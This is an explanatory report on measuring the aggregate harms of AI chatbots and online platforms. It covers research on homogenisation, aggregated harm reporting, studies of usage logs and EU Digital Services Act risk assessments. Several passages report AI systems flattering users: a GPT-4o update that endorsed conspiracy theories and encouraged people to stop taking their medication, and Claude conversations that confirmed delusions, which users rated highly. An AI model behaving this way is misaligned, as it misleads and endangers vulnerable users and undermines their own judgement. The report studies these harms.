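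*When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that, in most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher for AI research than for other research. Papers using non-AI methods showed no such concentration, which suggests that papers don't cluster on a few topics merely because they share a type of method. But "non-AI methods" covers everything from interviews to microscopes. A single new technique, such as gene sequencing in its early years, would be a fairer comparison.

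AI can also widen research when it supplies data that scientists lacked. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, provided predictions for proteins whose structure nobody had determined. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on those proteins grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. Early-stage drug development has not shown a similar increase so far. The growth in basic research fits the view that scientists go where the data are, and it means that AI's effect on the range of science depends on which data it provides.

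Future AI systems may have a different effect if they choose the research questions themselves. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI agents' research ideas covered a 7.5% narrower range than human papers in the same areas, and that different models' ideas often overlapped. These ideas were only proposals, and scientists might pursue only the unusual ones.

### Whether anyone is worse off

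None of these studies measures a loss to society from reduced variety. Hao's team argues that if researchers crowd around data-rich problems, basic questions could go unanswered, but also that overlapping work can make results more reliable. To show a net loss, researchers would need to count something like discoveries or failed replications. The measured effects on individual scientists are mostly beneficial, and AI help with English may allow people to publish who could not before.

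Kosch and colleagues did find a possible harm to readers, as the conference papers became harder to read. In 2022 their average score entered the range that a standard readability formula classes as "very difficult". Readability began to decline before ChatGPT, though Kosch's team thinks AI sped up the decline. The formula was also designed for school texts.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that AI makes students' application essays converge on what institutions want to hear and hides applicants' own backgrounds. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which draws on 7,462 applications to a US master's programme between 2020 and 2025, reports that applicants who use AI are penalized. Because the number of places is fixed, though, this penalty benefits other applicants. The aggregate harm would be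 that essays no longer help admissions officers tell applicants apart. A university could test this by checking whether essay ratings predict students' later performance less well than they did before 2023.

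## User reports and company usage logs

Much of what people do with AI is never made public. If someone asks a chatbot every night whether to leave her husband, those conversations won't appear in papers, podcasts or forums. Evaluators can learn about such use from people who report problems, companies that store the conversations, or volunteers who share their own records.

### Reports from the people affected

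In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that the model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that this problem affected all kinds of users and made for funny or alarming posts. A fault that harms a small group in a less striking way might never attract attention.

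Under a proposal called aggregated individual reporting, people affected by an AI system would report bad experiences to an administrator, who would combine the reports over time and act if a pattern emerged. The administrator could be the developer, a hospital that bought the product, or a government agency. The proposal draws on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US database of possible vaccine side effects. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they contain little information about how any one system usually behaves.

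### A statistical test that runs as reports arrive

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a system harms some groups more than others. The test raises an alarm if any group's share of the reports is more than *β* times its share of everyone who deals with the system.

Suppose a regulator collects reports from people who think a lender wrongly refused them a loan. Applicants over 60 make up 10% of all applicants, and the regulator sets *β* at 1.5, so it wants to know whether they file more than 15% of the reports. The test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each report coming from an older applicant:

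new balance = old balance × [1 + *λ*(*x* − *βμ*)]

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if not, *μ* is the group's share of applicants, and *λ* is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. When *λ* is 1, the balance grows by 85% after a report from an older applicant and shrinks by 15% after any other. If older applicants file exactly 15% of reports, gains and losses cancel out on average (0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1). If they file 40% of reports, and those reports are evenly spread among the rest, the balance reaches about $4 after 10 reports, $20 after 20 and $86 after 30.

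A gambler with no advantage has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever turning $1 into $50. If the regulator tracks five groups and raises an alarm when any balance reaches $50, the chance of ever flagging a group that files no more than its allowed share of reports is at most 5 × 1/50, or 10%. This limit holds however long the test runs and however often the regulator checks the balances. But someone who repeats an ordinary significance test after every report will eventually get a false alarm. The researchers' version also adjusts *λ* as reports come in to detect real differences sooner.

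The guarantee covers only the claim that a group is overrepresented among the reports. To conclude that the group suffers more harm, the regulator has to assume something about who reports. If older applicants file at most *b* times as many reports per wrongful refusal as applicants in general, then

older applicants' rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ *β* ÷ *b*

With *β* at 1.5 and *b* at 1.25, older applicants suffer wrongful refusals at least 1.2 times as often as average. If *b* could be as high as 2, the lower bound falls to 0.75, and the alarm doesn't show that older applicants are worse off. The regulator can't learn *b* from the reports, and a newspaper campaign urging pensioners to complain could raise it suddenly.

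The researchers tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid vaccination. With 29 groups defined by age and sex, and *β* set to 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports. Studies later confirmed that young men were most at risk. But the researchers knew which side effect to look for, and VAERS includes reports that doctors and manufacturers must file. An AI reporting system that relied on volunteers would probably receive fewer reports.

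In a second trial, they simulated complaints from mortgage applicants whom three large US lenders had refused. They wanted to find groups whose members were often refused despite healthy finances. If everyone who was refused complained, the test needed an average of 519 reports to flag a group when *β* was 1.2, and 9,977 when it was 1.8. With *β* at 1.2, the first group flagged had such refusals at 1.65 times the average rate. That figure stayed the same when people with weaker finances were most likely to complain.

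The main weakness of reporting for aggregate harms is that people have to notice something wrong. A job applicant knows she has been rejected, but a student whose essay resembles 29 others has nothing to report. The test also compares groups, so it would miss a harm that affects everyone equally. Reporting is better suited to detecting when the same people are rejected everywhere, particularly if the administrator collects reports about an algorithm that several banks share. The form would need to ask which other lenders had refused the applicant.

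### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Social media posts can serve as informal reports. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. They used a program called a sparse autoencoder to find recurring features in the posts, such as login problems or requests for help, rather than choosing the features in advance. A language model then marked which posts had each feature. The researchers tracked the share of posts with each of 86 features over time and checked whether the trends changed at the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases.

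Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to climb around the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The two kinds of post came mostly from different people, and only 364 posts covered both topics, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship.

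The method could place a change in trend only at a release date, so the match with GPT-4o's release is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI had also added memory of past conversations to ChatGPT in April 2024. Dai and colleagues therefore don't claim that GPT-4o caused the rise.

They also tested whether someone watching the forum could have detected the rise as it happened, using the same kind of test as for the vaccine reports. The test would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering update made ChatGPT's emotional effects a public controversy. However, the researchers already knew to watch for therapy. An alert about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have come at about the same time, and people might not have thought it important. When the researchers used features learned only from the forum's first 16 weeks, the test never raised an alert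 about therapy. OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a possible concern in August 2024, so the forum would mainly have provided evidence that the behaviour was growing.

Reddit users are more likely than the general public to be young, male, white and educated, and they post about what seems new or upsetting, so a feature's share of posts is a poor guide to its share of use. Posts about programming, for example, became rarer, perhaps because programming with ChatGPT had become routine. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints involved emotional support or attachment, but OpenAI's economists found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. People may care intensely about a use that accounts for few messages, but forums also attract the people who care most.

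The same caution applies to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which sorted 18 months of Reddit posts into types of AI harm and classed 14% as psychological distress. The posts were selected for mentioning harm, so 14% is not the share of AI users who experienced distress.

### How companies study conversations without reading them

Companies can count what happens in private conversations, including those of people who never complain. To protect privacy, they have language models read the conversations. In Anthropic's Clio system, a model rates each conversation on fixed scales and summarises the relevant behaviour. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group without identifying anyone. Researchers work with the counts and the group descriptions.

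In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as a person coming to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they rated the potential severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them.

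A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In checks against human ratings, the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human's. This standard is lenient because it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe".

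Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of conversations about software. In some conversations, users had already acted. For example, some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it and that it hadn't sounded like them.

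Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations. A company that tested Claude on user satisfaction could therefore miss the problem or make it worse. Such conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

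### From rare conversations to large numbers

In a service with 100 million conversations a day, a pattern with a rate of one in 10,000 appears in 10,000 conversations a day. The table shows the same calculation for Claude's rates.

| Pattern | Share of conversations | Cases per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
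| Signs that the user had acted against their values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% | 300,000 |

These figures are only a rough guide to what a larger service might find, since another chatbot would have different users and give different answers. They are also counts of conversations, not people, so 10,000 cases a day could come from 10,000 new people each day or from the same 10,000 people all year.

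At these rates, small classifier errors can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose that 10,000 of 100 million conversations contain a harmful pattern, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It will flag 9,000 real cases and about 100,000 false ones, so the number of flagged conversations will be about 11 times the number of harmful ones. Human reviewers could correct the estimate by checking a random sample of flagged conversations, but the company would need users' permission or have to weaken its privacy promise.

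OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users for late 2025, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people a week. We can't compare these rates with Anthropic's, because the companies used different definitions and Anthropic counted conversations rather than users or messages. Anthropic has published its classifier instructions, so other companies could apply the same definitions.

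### Emotional use among ChatGPT's heaviest users

An average can hide a small group of people with a serious problem. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) followed individual accounts for three months in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Instead of recruiting participants for this part, the researchers compared anyone who was among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day with randomly chosen voice users. Across the study, 25 automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the use of pet names.

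Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but some in the top tenth triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Most users' behaviour changed little over the three months, although a few showed more emotional signs and others fewer. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives caused these changes.

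The researchers also ran a four-week experiment, which 981 people completed. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different conversation topics. Participants who spent the most time using ChatGPT ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers hadn't assigned the amount of use, and lonelier people may simply have talked to it more. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show how they would have felt without it.

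### One person on four services

A company sees only how people use its own product, however good its classifiers are. Suppose a person spends an hour a day on each of a video feed, a chatbot, a companion app and a game, all run by different companies. If each company treats three hours a day as a warning sign, each will record this person as a moderate user and none will notice the four-hour total.

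Adding up the companies' totals wouldn't solve this. In the table, the two populations are very different, but every company's records look the same.

| Population | Services per person | Daily hours per person | Each company's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million people | 4 | 4 | 1 million users, 1 hour each |
| 4 million people | 1 | 1 | 1 million users, 1 hour each |

The companies would have to link each person's accounts, which would create a detailed record of private life. Even one company's figures may omit some of its products. For example, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) leaves out the coding tool Codex and the versions of ChatGPT for businesses and schools.

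A company can also mistake the loss of its most affected users for a reduction in harm. If ChatGPT starts discouraging emotional attachment and the most attached users move to a companion app, OpenAI's records will show less attachment even if those people are no better off. Anthropic's study captured even less of each user's behavior, because it examined each conversation separately. A user who asked Claude to make one decision for her in each of 50 conversations could look like 50 people who each asked once.

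### Following volunteers across products

Users can supply records that companies won't combine. In data donation, volunteers download their history from each service and give it to researchers, who link the files under one code number. This gives exact records of past use, but only from services that let people download them. Alternatively, members of a panel can install a phone app that takes a screenshot every few seconds. Software then identifies the open product and what it shows. Screenshots cover every app on the phone, including new ones, but they also capture messages from friends who never agreed to take part.

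Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used donated conversations to study how people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan use ChatGPT. According to Dai and colleagues, Chowdhury and Garimella found that emotional engagement grew over time, as it did on Reddit. This is useful support because it comes from transcripts rather than from what people chose to post about, although donors are also self-selected and the data cover only one company's chatbot.

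Allcott's team had to measure other apps to find that people who left Facebook moved most of the freed time to those apps. To study AI products similarly, researchers could recruit a random sample of the public, including people who use no chatbot, and record their use of every app for a year. They could then see whether people who cut back on one chatbot slept more, saw friends or used another chatbot instead. They could also find out which of the two populations in the table is closer to reality.

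Panels are less useful for rare problems. If 0.15% of people show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, a panel of 2,000 will contain about three such people. People with something to hide may also refuse to join, and others may behave differently while software is recording them. Few families in the Australian evaluation took part in its phone tracking.

Researchers could reach more of the rare cases by inviting people whom a company's classifiers had flagged to share records from all the services they use. They could also invite a random group of the company's other users. The company would have to send the invitations itself, so that researchers learned the identities only of people who agreed. Comparing the two groups would show whether people who seem dependent on one chatbot also rely heavily on others.

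## Platforms' risk assessments under the EU Digital Services Act

Companies decide what to publish from their usage logs unless a law requires more. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to look for certain harms in their services every year, take steps to reduce them, and publish what they found.

The DSA calls the harms that platforms must assess "systemic risks". It lists these risks without defining the term, and they only partly overlap with aggregate harms. The list covers an injury to one child from an unsafe toy sold by an online shop, although that injury doesn't depend on what anyone else bought. It probably doesn't cover AI making students' essays more alike.

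### What the Act requires

The duties apply to VLOPs and VLOSEs, the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. People count as users even if they only watch or read. The final text, which the Council of the EU published in 2022, lists four categories of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content, which includes the sale of illegal products
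- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination, media pluralism and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing.

The Act opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its aims and guide its interpretation but don't impose duties of their own. One recital mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions, so the wellbeing category can cover attention capture.

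| Article | Duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates the service | The other duties begin four months after it notifies the company |
| 34 | The company assesses its systemic risks | By the day the duties begin, then at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks |
| 35 | The company takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" steps to reduce the risks it found | No fixed date |
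| 37 | An independent auditor checks whether the company complied | At least once a year |
| 40 | The company gives data to regulators and approved researchers | On request |
| 42 | The company publishes the assessment, the steps it took and the audit | Within three months of receiving the audit report |

The company must assess how severe and probable each risk is, and how its recommender system, moderation, terms of use, advertising and data handling affect that risk. The recitals suggest considering how many people a risk could affect and how hard the damage would be to undo. Under the recitals, companies should also examine legal content that contributes to a risk.

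The company pays for its own audit, although the auditor can't have sold it other services related to the matters audited in the previous year. The auditor judges whether the company met its legal duties and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor can therefore give a positive opinion without measuring how many people the service harms.

The public may see much less than the company knows, because the company can remove confidential information from the published version of its report. Regulators receive the complete report. The company must also keep its supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. According to the recitals, these documents include data from tests of its algorithms.

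Researchers can apply for data that isn't public. A national regulator approves them if they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests in the work, can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. Their study has to help people understand systemic risks or judge a company's efforts to reduce them. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would endanger its security or trade secrets.

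### How TikTok scored a risk to wellbeing

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment shows how a company turns a wellbeing risk into a score. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company treated "rabbit holes", in which a feed shows someone more and more sad videos after she takes an interest in one.

TikTok calls such videos "Concentrated Content". Its report acknowledges that watching them repeatedly may harm wellbeing even if every video follows the platform's rules. TikTok therefore accepts that small effects can add up over time. The company gave these ratings:

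| Step | Meaning | TikTok's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | Medium-High |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Likely |
| Inherent risk | Severity and probability combined, before any countermeasures | Medium-High |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after countermeasures | Medium |

As Isola points out, these ratings apply to a whole category called "Online Engagement Risks", which includes long hours of use, Concentrated Content (rabbit holes), unfavourable comparisons with other people, and dangerous challenges that teenagers might copy. The same ratings cover both adults and 13- to 17-year-olds. If rabbit holes were a severe risk to a small group of teenagers and the other risks were mild, nobody could tell from the overall rating.

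TikTok's evidence for lowering the risk from Medium-High to Medium also has little to do with rabbit holes. Its main countermeasure is a set of "dispersion" models, which try to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes, but the evidence it cites is its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Suppose 40 of the 100 videos a user would see in an evening are about loneliness, and one of those 40 breaks the rules. Removing that one would improve TikTok's removal figures, but the user would still see 39 videos about loneliness.

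TikTok's report doesn't say how many similar videos the dispersion models allow. According to Isola, TikTok also measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them, not by whether they help. TikTok could test dispersion by strengthening it for a random group of users, then comparing them with other users on how many similar videos they see and how they feel a month later. Regulators could use the results to judge whether the lower rating was justified, though the test would measure only a direct effect.

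### Why the companies' scores cannot be combined

Each company designs its own rating scale, so TikTok's ratings can't be added to other companies' ratings or even reliably compared with them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a study for the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, compared the scales that social media companies used in their 2024 reports.

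| Company | Levels of severity | Levels of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Google | no scale | no scale |
| Snapchat | 3 | 3 |
| Pinterest | 4 | 4 |
| LinkedIn | 5 | 4 |
| TikTok | 5 | 4 |
| X | 5 | 4 |

Even companies with the same number of levels assess severity differently. X and TikTok both consider how many people a risk affects. X also considers how serious the risk is and whether the damage is repairable, while TikTok considers how far the harm extends into society, what kind of harm it is and which groups suffer it.

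The final ratings are just as hard to compare. Pinterest rated the risk of illegal content as medium before countermeasures and low afterwards. Meta rated different kinds of illegal content on Facebook separately. Child sexual abuse material went from tier 5 to tier 2, hate speech from tier 4 to tier 2, and violations of intellectual property stayed at tier 2. We can't tell whether Pinterest's "low" means more or less risk than Facebook's tier 2. We also can't tell whether the three risks on Facebook are now equally large, since a tier can cover a wide range.

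Converting the scores to a common scale wouldn't make them comparable. In an invented example, two video apps each delay their teenage users' bedtime by 25 minutes a night. The first company uses three severity levels, with boundaries at 30 and 60 minutes, so it rates this harm as level 1. The second uses five levels, with boundaries at 10, 20, 40 and 60 minutes, so it rates the same harm as level 3. Converted to percentages of the maximum, the scores are 33% and 60%, which makes the second app look almost twice as harmful.

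A common scale would make the two apps comparable, but regulators still couldn't add their scores to get a total. If three apps each delay bedtime by 25 minutes, all three get level 1 on the first company's scale. A teenager who uses all of them could go to bed 75 minutes late, which would be level 3 if a single app had caused it. But level 1 covers delays from 0 to 30 minutes, so three level 1 ratings could also mean almost no delay. To calculate the total, regulators would need to know how many minutes of delay each app causes, how many teenagers use more than one app, and how much time on one app replaces time on another.

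### The Board's yearly reports

The national regulators who enforce the DSA meet as the European Board for Digital Services. Article 35 requires the Board, with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and the best ways to reduce them. The Board published the first report in November 2025 and adopted the second on 1 July 2026. The second report (European Board for Digital Services, 2026) draws on assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, Google Search and Bing, as well as audits, research and submissions from more than 30 outside organisations.

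Very different services mention compulsive use in their risk assessments. The online clothing retailers Shein and Zalando describe potentially addictive features, as do social media companies. The pornography site XVideos lists compulsive viewing as a risk, but adds that researchers have declined to classify it as an addiction. The Board also notes that a recommender designed to hold people's attention may lead to addiction-like behaviour even if none of the content is harmful. These reports show that the same type of risk exists on many services, but not how many people encounter it on more than one.

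The Board also warns that companies may choose a countermeasure because it is cheap or easy to introduce, and that a company's mention of screen-time tools does not prove that they work. Neither report identifies any measure as a best practice, or even a good one. Poland's telecoms regulator, UKE, mistakenly told readers in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025) that the Board's first report presented a set of effective measures.

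### What the critics get right

The first report states that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". Watolla quotes this sentence as evidence that the report covered only risks that had already materialised, even though the Act also requires companies to assess foreseeable ones, but the sentence means the opposite. The second report repeats it and explains that a risk of harm is different from harm that has occurred. The reports' main limitation is that readers can't find out from the Board how much harm has happened.

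Her other criticisms are better supported. Article 35 requires the Board to identify best practices, which it has not yet done. The Board replies that the law is at an early stage and that future reports will draw on enforcement decisions and on research using data from Article 40. Article 35 also requires a breakdown of risks by country where applicable, but the second report organizes its chapter on risks by the Act's four categories rather than by country.

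Watolla also found that readers of the first report couldn't trace its claims to their sources. The second report ends with a long list of sources, but its main text still attributes many points only to "some providers" or "some CSOs" (civil society organisations). The list includes *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, which the European Centre for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published in March 2026. A reader trying to learn how those lessons influenced the Board would have to compare the two documents point by point.

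In a paper on the companies' first round of reports, two campaign groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, found little data on whether the companies' countermeasures worked. They rightly point out that the Act requires these measures to be effective, although the requirement is in Article 35, not Article 34 as they cite. They accept that the lack of a standard format may have helped companies discover unexpected problems at first. Now that regulators have seen a range of approaches, the groups want the Commission to set a more consistent structure and data requirements so that outsiders can compare the reports.

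For the second round, Liberties and EPD judged the reports by four standards taken from Articles 34 and 35. One is whether a company looks for risks in its own design or mainly blames people who misuse the service. This is a fair reading of Article 34, which covers both design and misuse. Watolla cites X's 2024 report, which describes a "multi-platform risk environment" and emphasises bad actors who misuse X as they misuse other platforms. X recognised that risks cross between services, but Watolla thinks it used this to shift responsibility away from itself. The second study concentrates on civic discourse and elections, so it is only indirect evidence of how well companies assess risks to wellbeing.

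The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre on technology policy, similarly found that most first-round assessments and audits paid too little attention to platform design and gave too few details of their data, metrics and methods. Some of the organisations that advised the Board want companies to publish the results of experiments on features such as recommender systems. Those results would be much better evidence than a rating of "Medium", but experiments on individual users would still miss spillovers.

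### The Temu decision

The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. On 28 May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million. The Board calls this the first decision against a company under the risk-assessment rules. It was the second fine under the DSA and the largest so far, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, which was the first.

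The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives evidence from products that an independent testing organisation bought on Temu for the Commission. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to severe safety risks, such as chemicals above the legal limit or small parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Data from customs and product-safety authorities also showed high rates of illegal products. The announcement doesn't give the exact percentages.

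In its 2024 risk assessment, Temu seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products. The company relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. It also failed to properly assess whether its recommender system and its payments to influencers could help illegal products spread.

Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, reports that Temu disagreed with the decision and was considering its options. The company had until 28 August to submit a plan for fixing its assessment. The Board then had a month to give its opinion and the Commission another month to decide, so a final decision would come at about the end of October.

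A laboratory can test a charger, so the Commission could check Temu's conclusions without relying on Temu's data. A company's rating of its effect on wellbeing would be much harder to check. Test accounts could show how many sad videos a feed recommends, but not how a teenager feels after watching them.

### TikTok and Meta

The Commission addressed this harder problem on 6 February 2026, when it published preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act. It objected to features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission found that the constant flow of content puts users' brains into "autopilot mode" (Tamsut, 2026, *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*).

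The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design* lists the evidence the Commission used: TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, its answers to formal questions, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The Commission thought parental controls might not work because parents need time and skill to set them up. It wanted TikTok to change its basic design by gradually disabling infinite scroll, adapting its recommender, and introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night.

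TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, according to Gizmodo's *EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law*. The public can't fully judge this dispute, because the Commission has seen internal data that outsiders haven't. That data may matter a lot, since published experiments on social media mostly find small effects on individual users' wellbeing.

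In July the Commission also issued preliminary findings about addictive design at Meta. Jahangir had reported in May that regulators, in their proceedings against Meta, were examining how the company constructs and justifies its risk assessments, as well as the harms that follow.

The European Commission addressed TikTok again on 6 November in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission concluded that this can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called the findings EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok can examine the evidence and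 respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments, according to Martin, but the Commission found that it hadn't properly analysed them or introduced suitable safeguards. Such findings could discourage companies from being frank, since regulators can use their assessments against them. But the Temu case shows that underestimating a problem is also risky.

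Changing one app may do little to reduce the total harm. Suppose TikTok disables infinite scroll and its users spend 30 minutes less a day on the app, but 25 of those minutes go to similar videos on YouTube and Instagram. TikTok could report a large improvement even though its users watch only 5 minutes less in total. This is realistic because people who left Instagram in the 2020 election experiment spent all the freed time on other apps. To find out whether a change helped, the Commission would need to measure what TikTok users did on other platforms.

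### ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to come under these rules in its own right. All three services had declared at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must now assess risks including negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental wellbeing.

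It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the assessment has to cover. The Commission's announcement names ChatGPT itself, not only its web search, and Article 34 includes a service's "related systems". But the legal category is still "search engine", so OpenAI could try to exclude conversations that arguably aren't searches, such as those in which someone asks every night whether to leave her husband. An assessment without such conversations would miss much of the emotional use that researchers have found in ChatGPT's logs and on Reddit.

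The designation also doesn't cover other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models. If ChatGPT and twenty smaller apps gave people the same bad advice because they shared a model, OpenAI's assessment would address only ChatGPT's part of the problem.

Under Article 33, OpenAI's duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, which would be 31 December 2026 if OpenAI received notice on the day of the announcement. The Commission's announcement gives the deadline as "by January 2027".

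OpenAI's first assessment is due by then, but the public may have to wait much longer to read it. The company has three months to publish it after receiving an audit report, and audits are yearly. If the first auditor reports a full year after the duties begin, OpenAI will have until around the end of March 2028 to publish. The assessment would then describe a version of ChatGPT that was more than a year old.

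Google Search is already a VLOSE, so researchers can seek data about its AI features now. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies how algorithms affect society, has requested data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. Such data could show whether people who ask the same question now visit fewer websites, or whether the summaries keep citing the same few sources. Either finding would be useful evidence on epistemic homogenization. But people also get answers from ChatGPT and Bing. The public may still see a wide variety of sources if those services cite different ones from Google, but if they all cite the same ones, the loss of variety is worse than Google's data alone would suggest.

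### Whether anyone has to estimate the combined effect

Article 34 of the DSA requires each company to assess the risks that stem from its own service, and the assessment must be "specific to their services". The Commission reinforced this requirement in its Temu decision, which criticised the company for relying on information about its whole sector. No article of the DSA requires anyone to estimate the combined effect of several services.

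Suppose the ten video apps that each add 8 minutes to a person's day were all VLOPs. Each company could accurately report a small increase and comply with Article 34, and nobody would have to find out whether the total increase was 32 minutes or 80. Meta assesses Facebook and Instagram in separate reports, even though it could study people who use both.

The Act arguably requires companies, implicitly, to look beyond their own services. An extra 8 minutes on one app may do more harm to someone who has already spent hours on others, so a company can't judge the severity of its own contribution without knowing something about the rest of its users' day. The recitals give this reading some support because they tell companies to use the best available information. But a company that accepted this reading would still estimate only its own contribution, and other companies wouldn't have to use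 the same method.

Several parts of the Act do deal with more than one service:

| Provision | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 88 | Companies should cooperate when they share a risk | It concerns reducing the risk, not measuring it, and creates no duty |
| Article 35(1) | Companies may cooperate through codes of conduct to reduce risks | Cooperation is one option among many |
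| Article 35(2) | The Board assesses the most prominent and recurrent risks each year | The Board doesn't have to calculate their combined effect |
| Article 40 | Approved researchers can request data from designated companies | Companies don't have to link one person's records across services |
| Article 45 | The Commission may invite several companies to write a code of conduct, with regular reports on results | Companies can decline |

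The Board's yearly report comes closest to assessing many services together. Its second edition recommends considering risk factors in combination, but the recommendation covers factors such as recommender systems, moderation and advertising, not the combined effect of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram on one person. A risk is "recurrent" if it keeps appearing, so the label doesn't show whether a risk in 20 companies' reports affects 20 separate groups of people or the same group 20 times.

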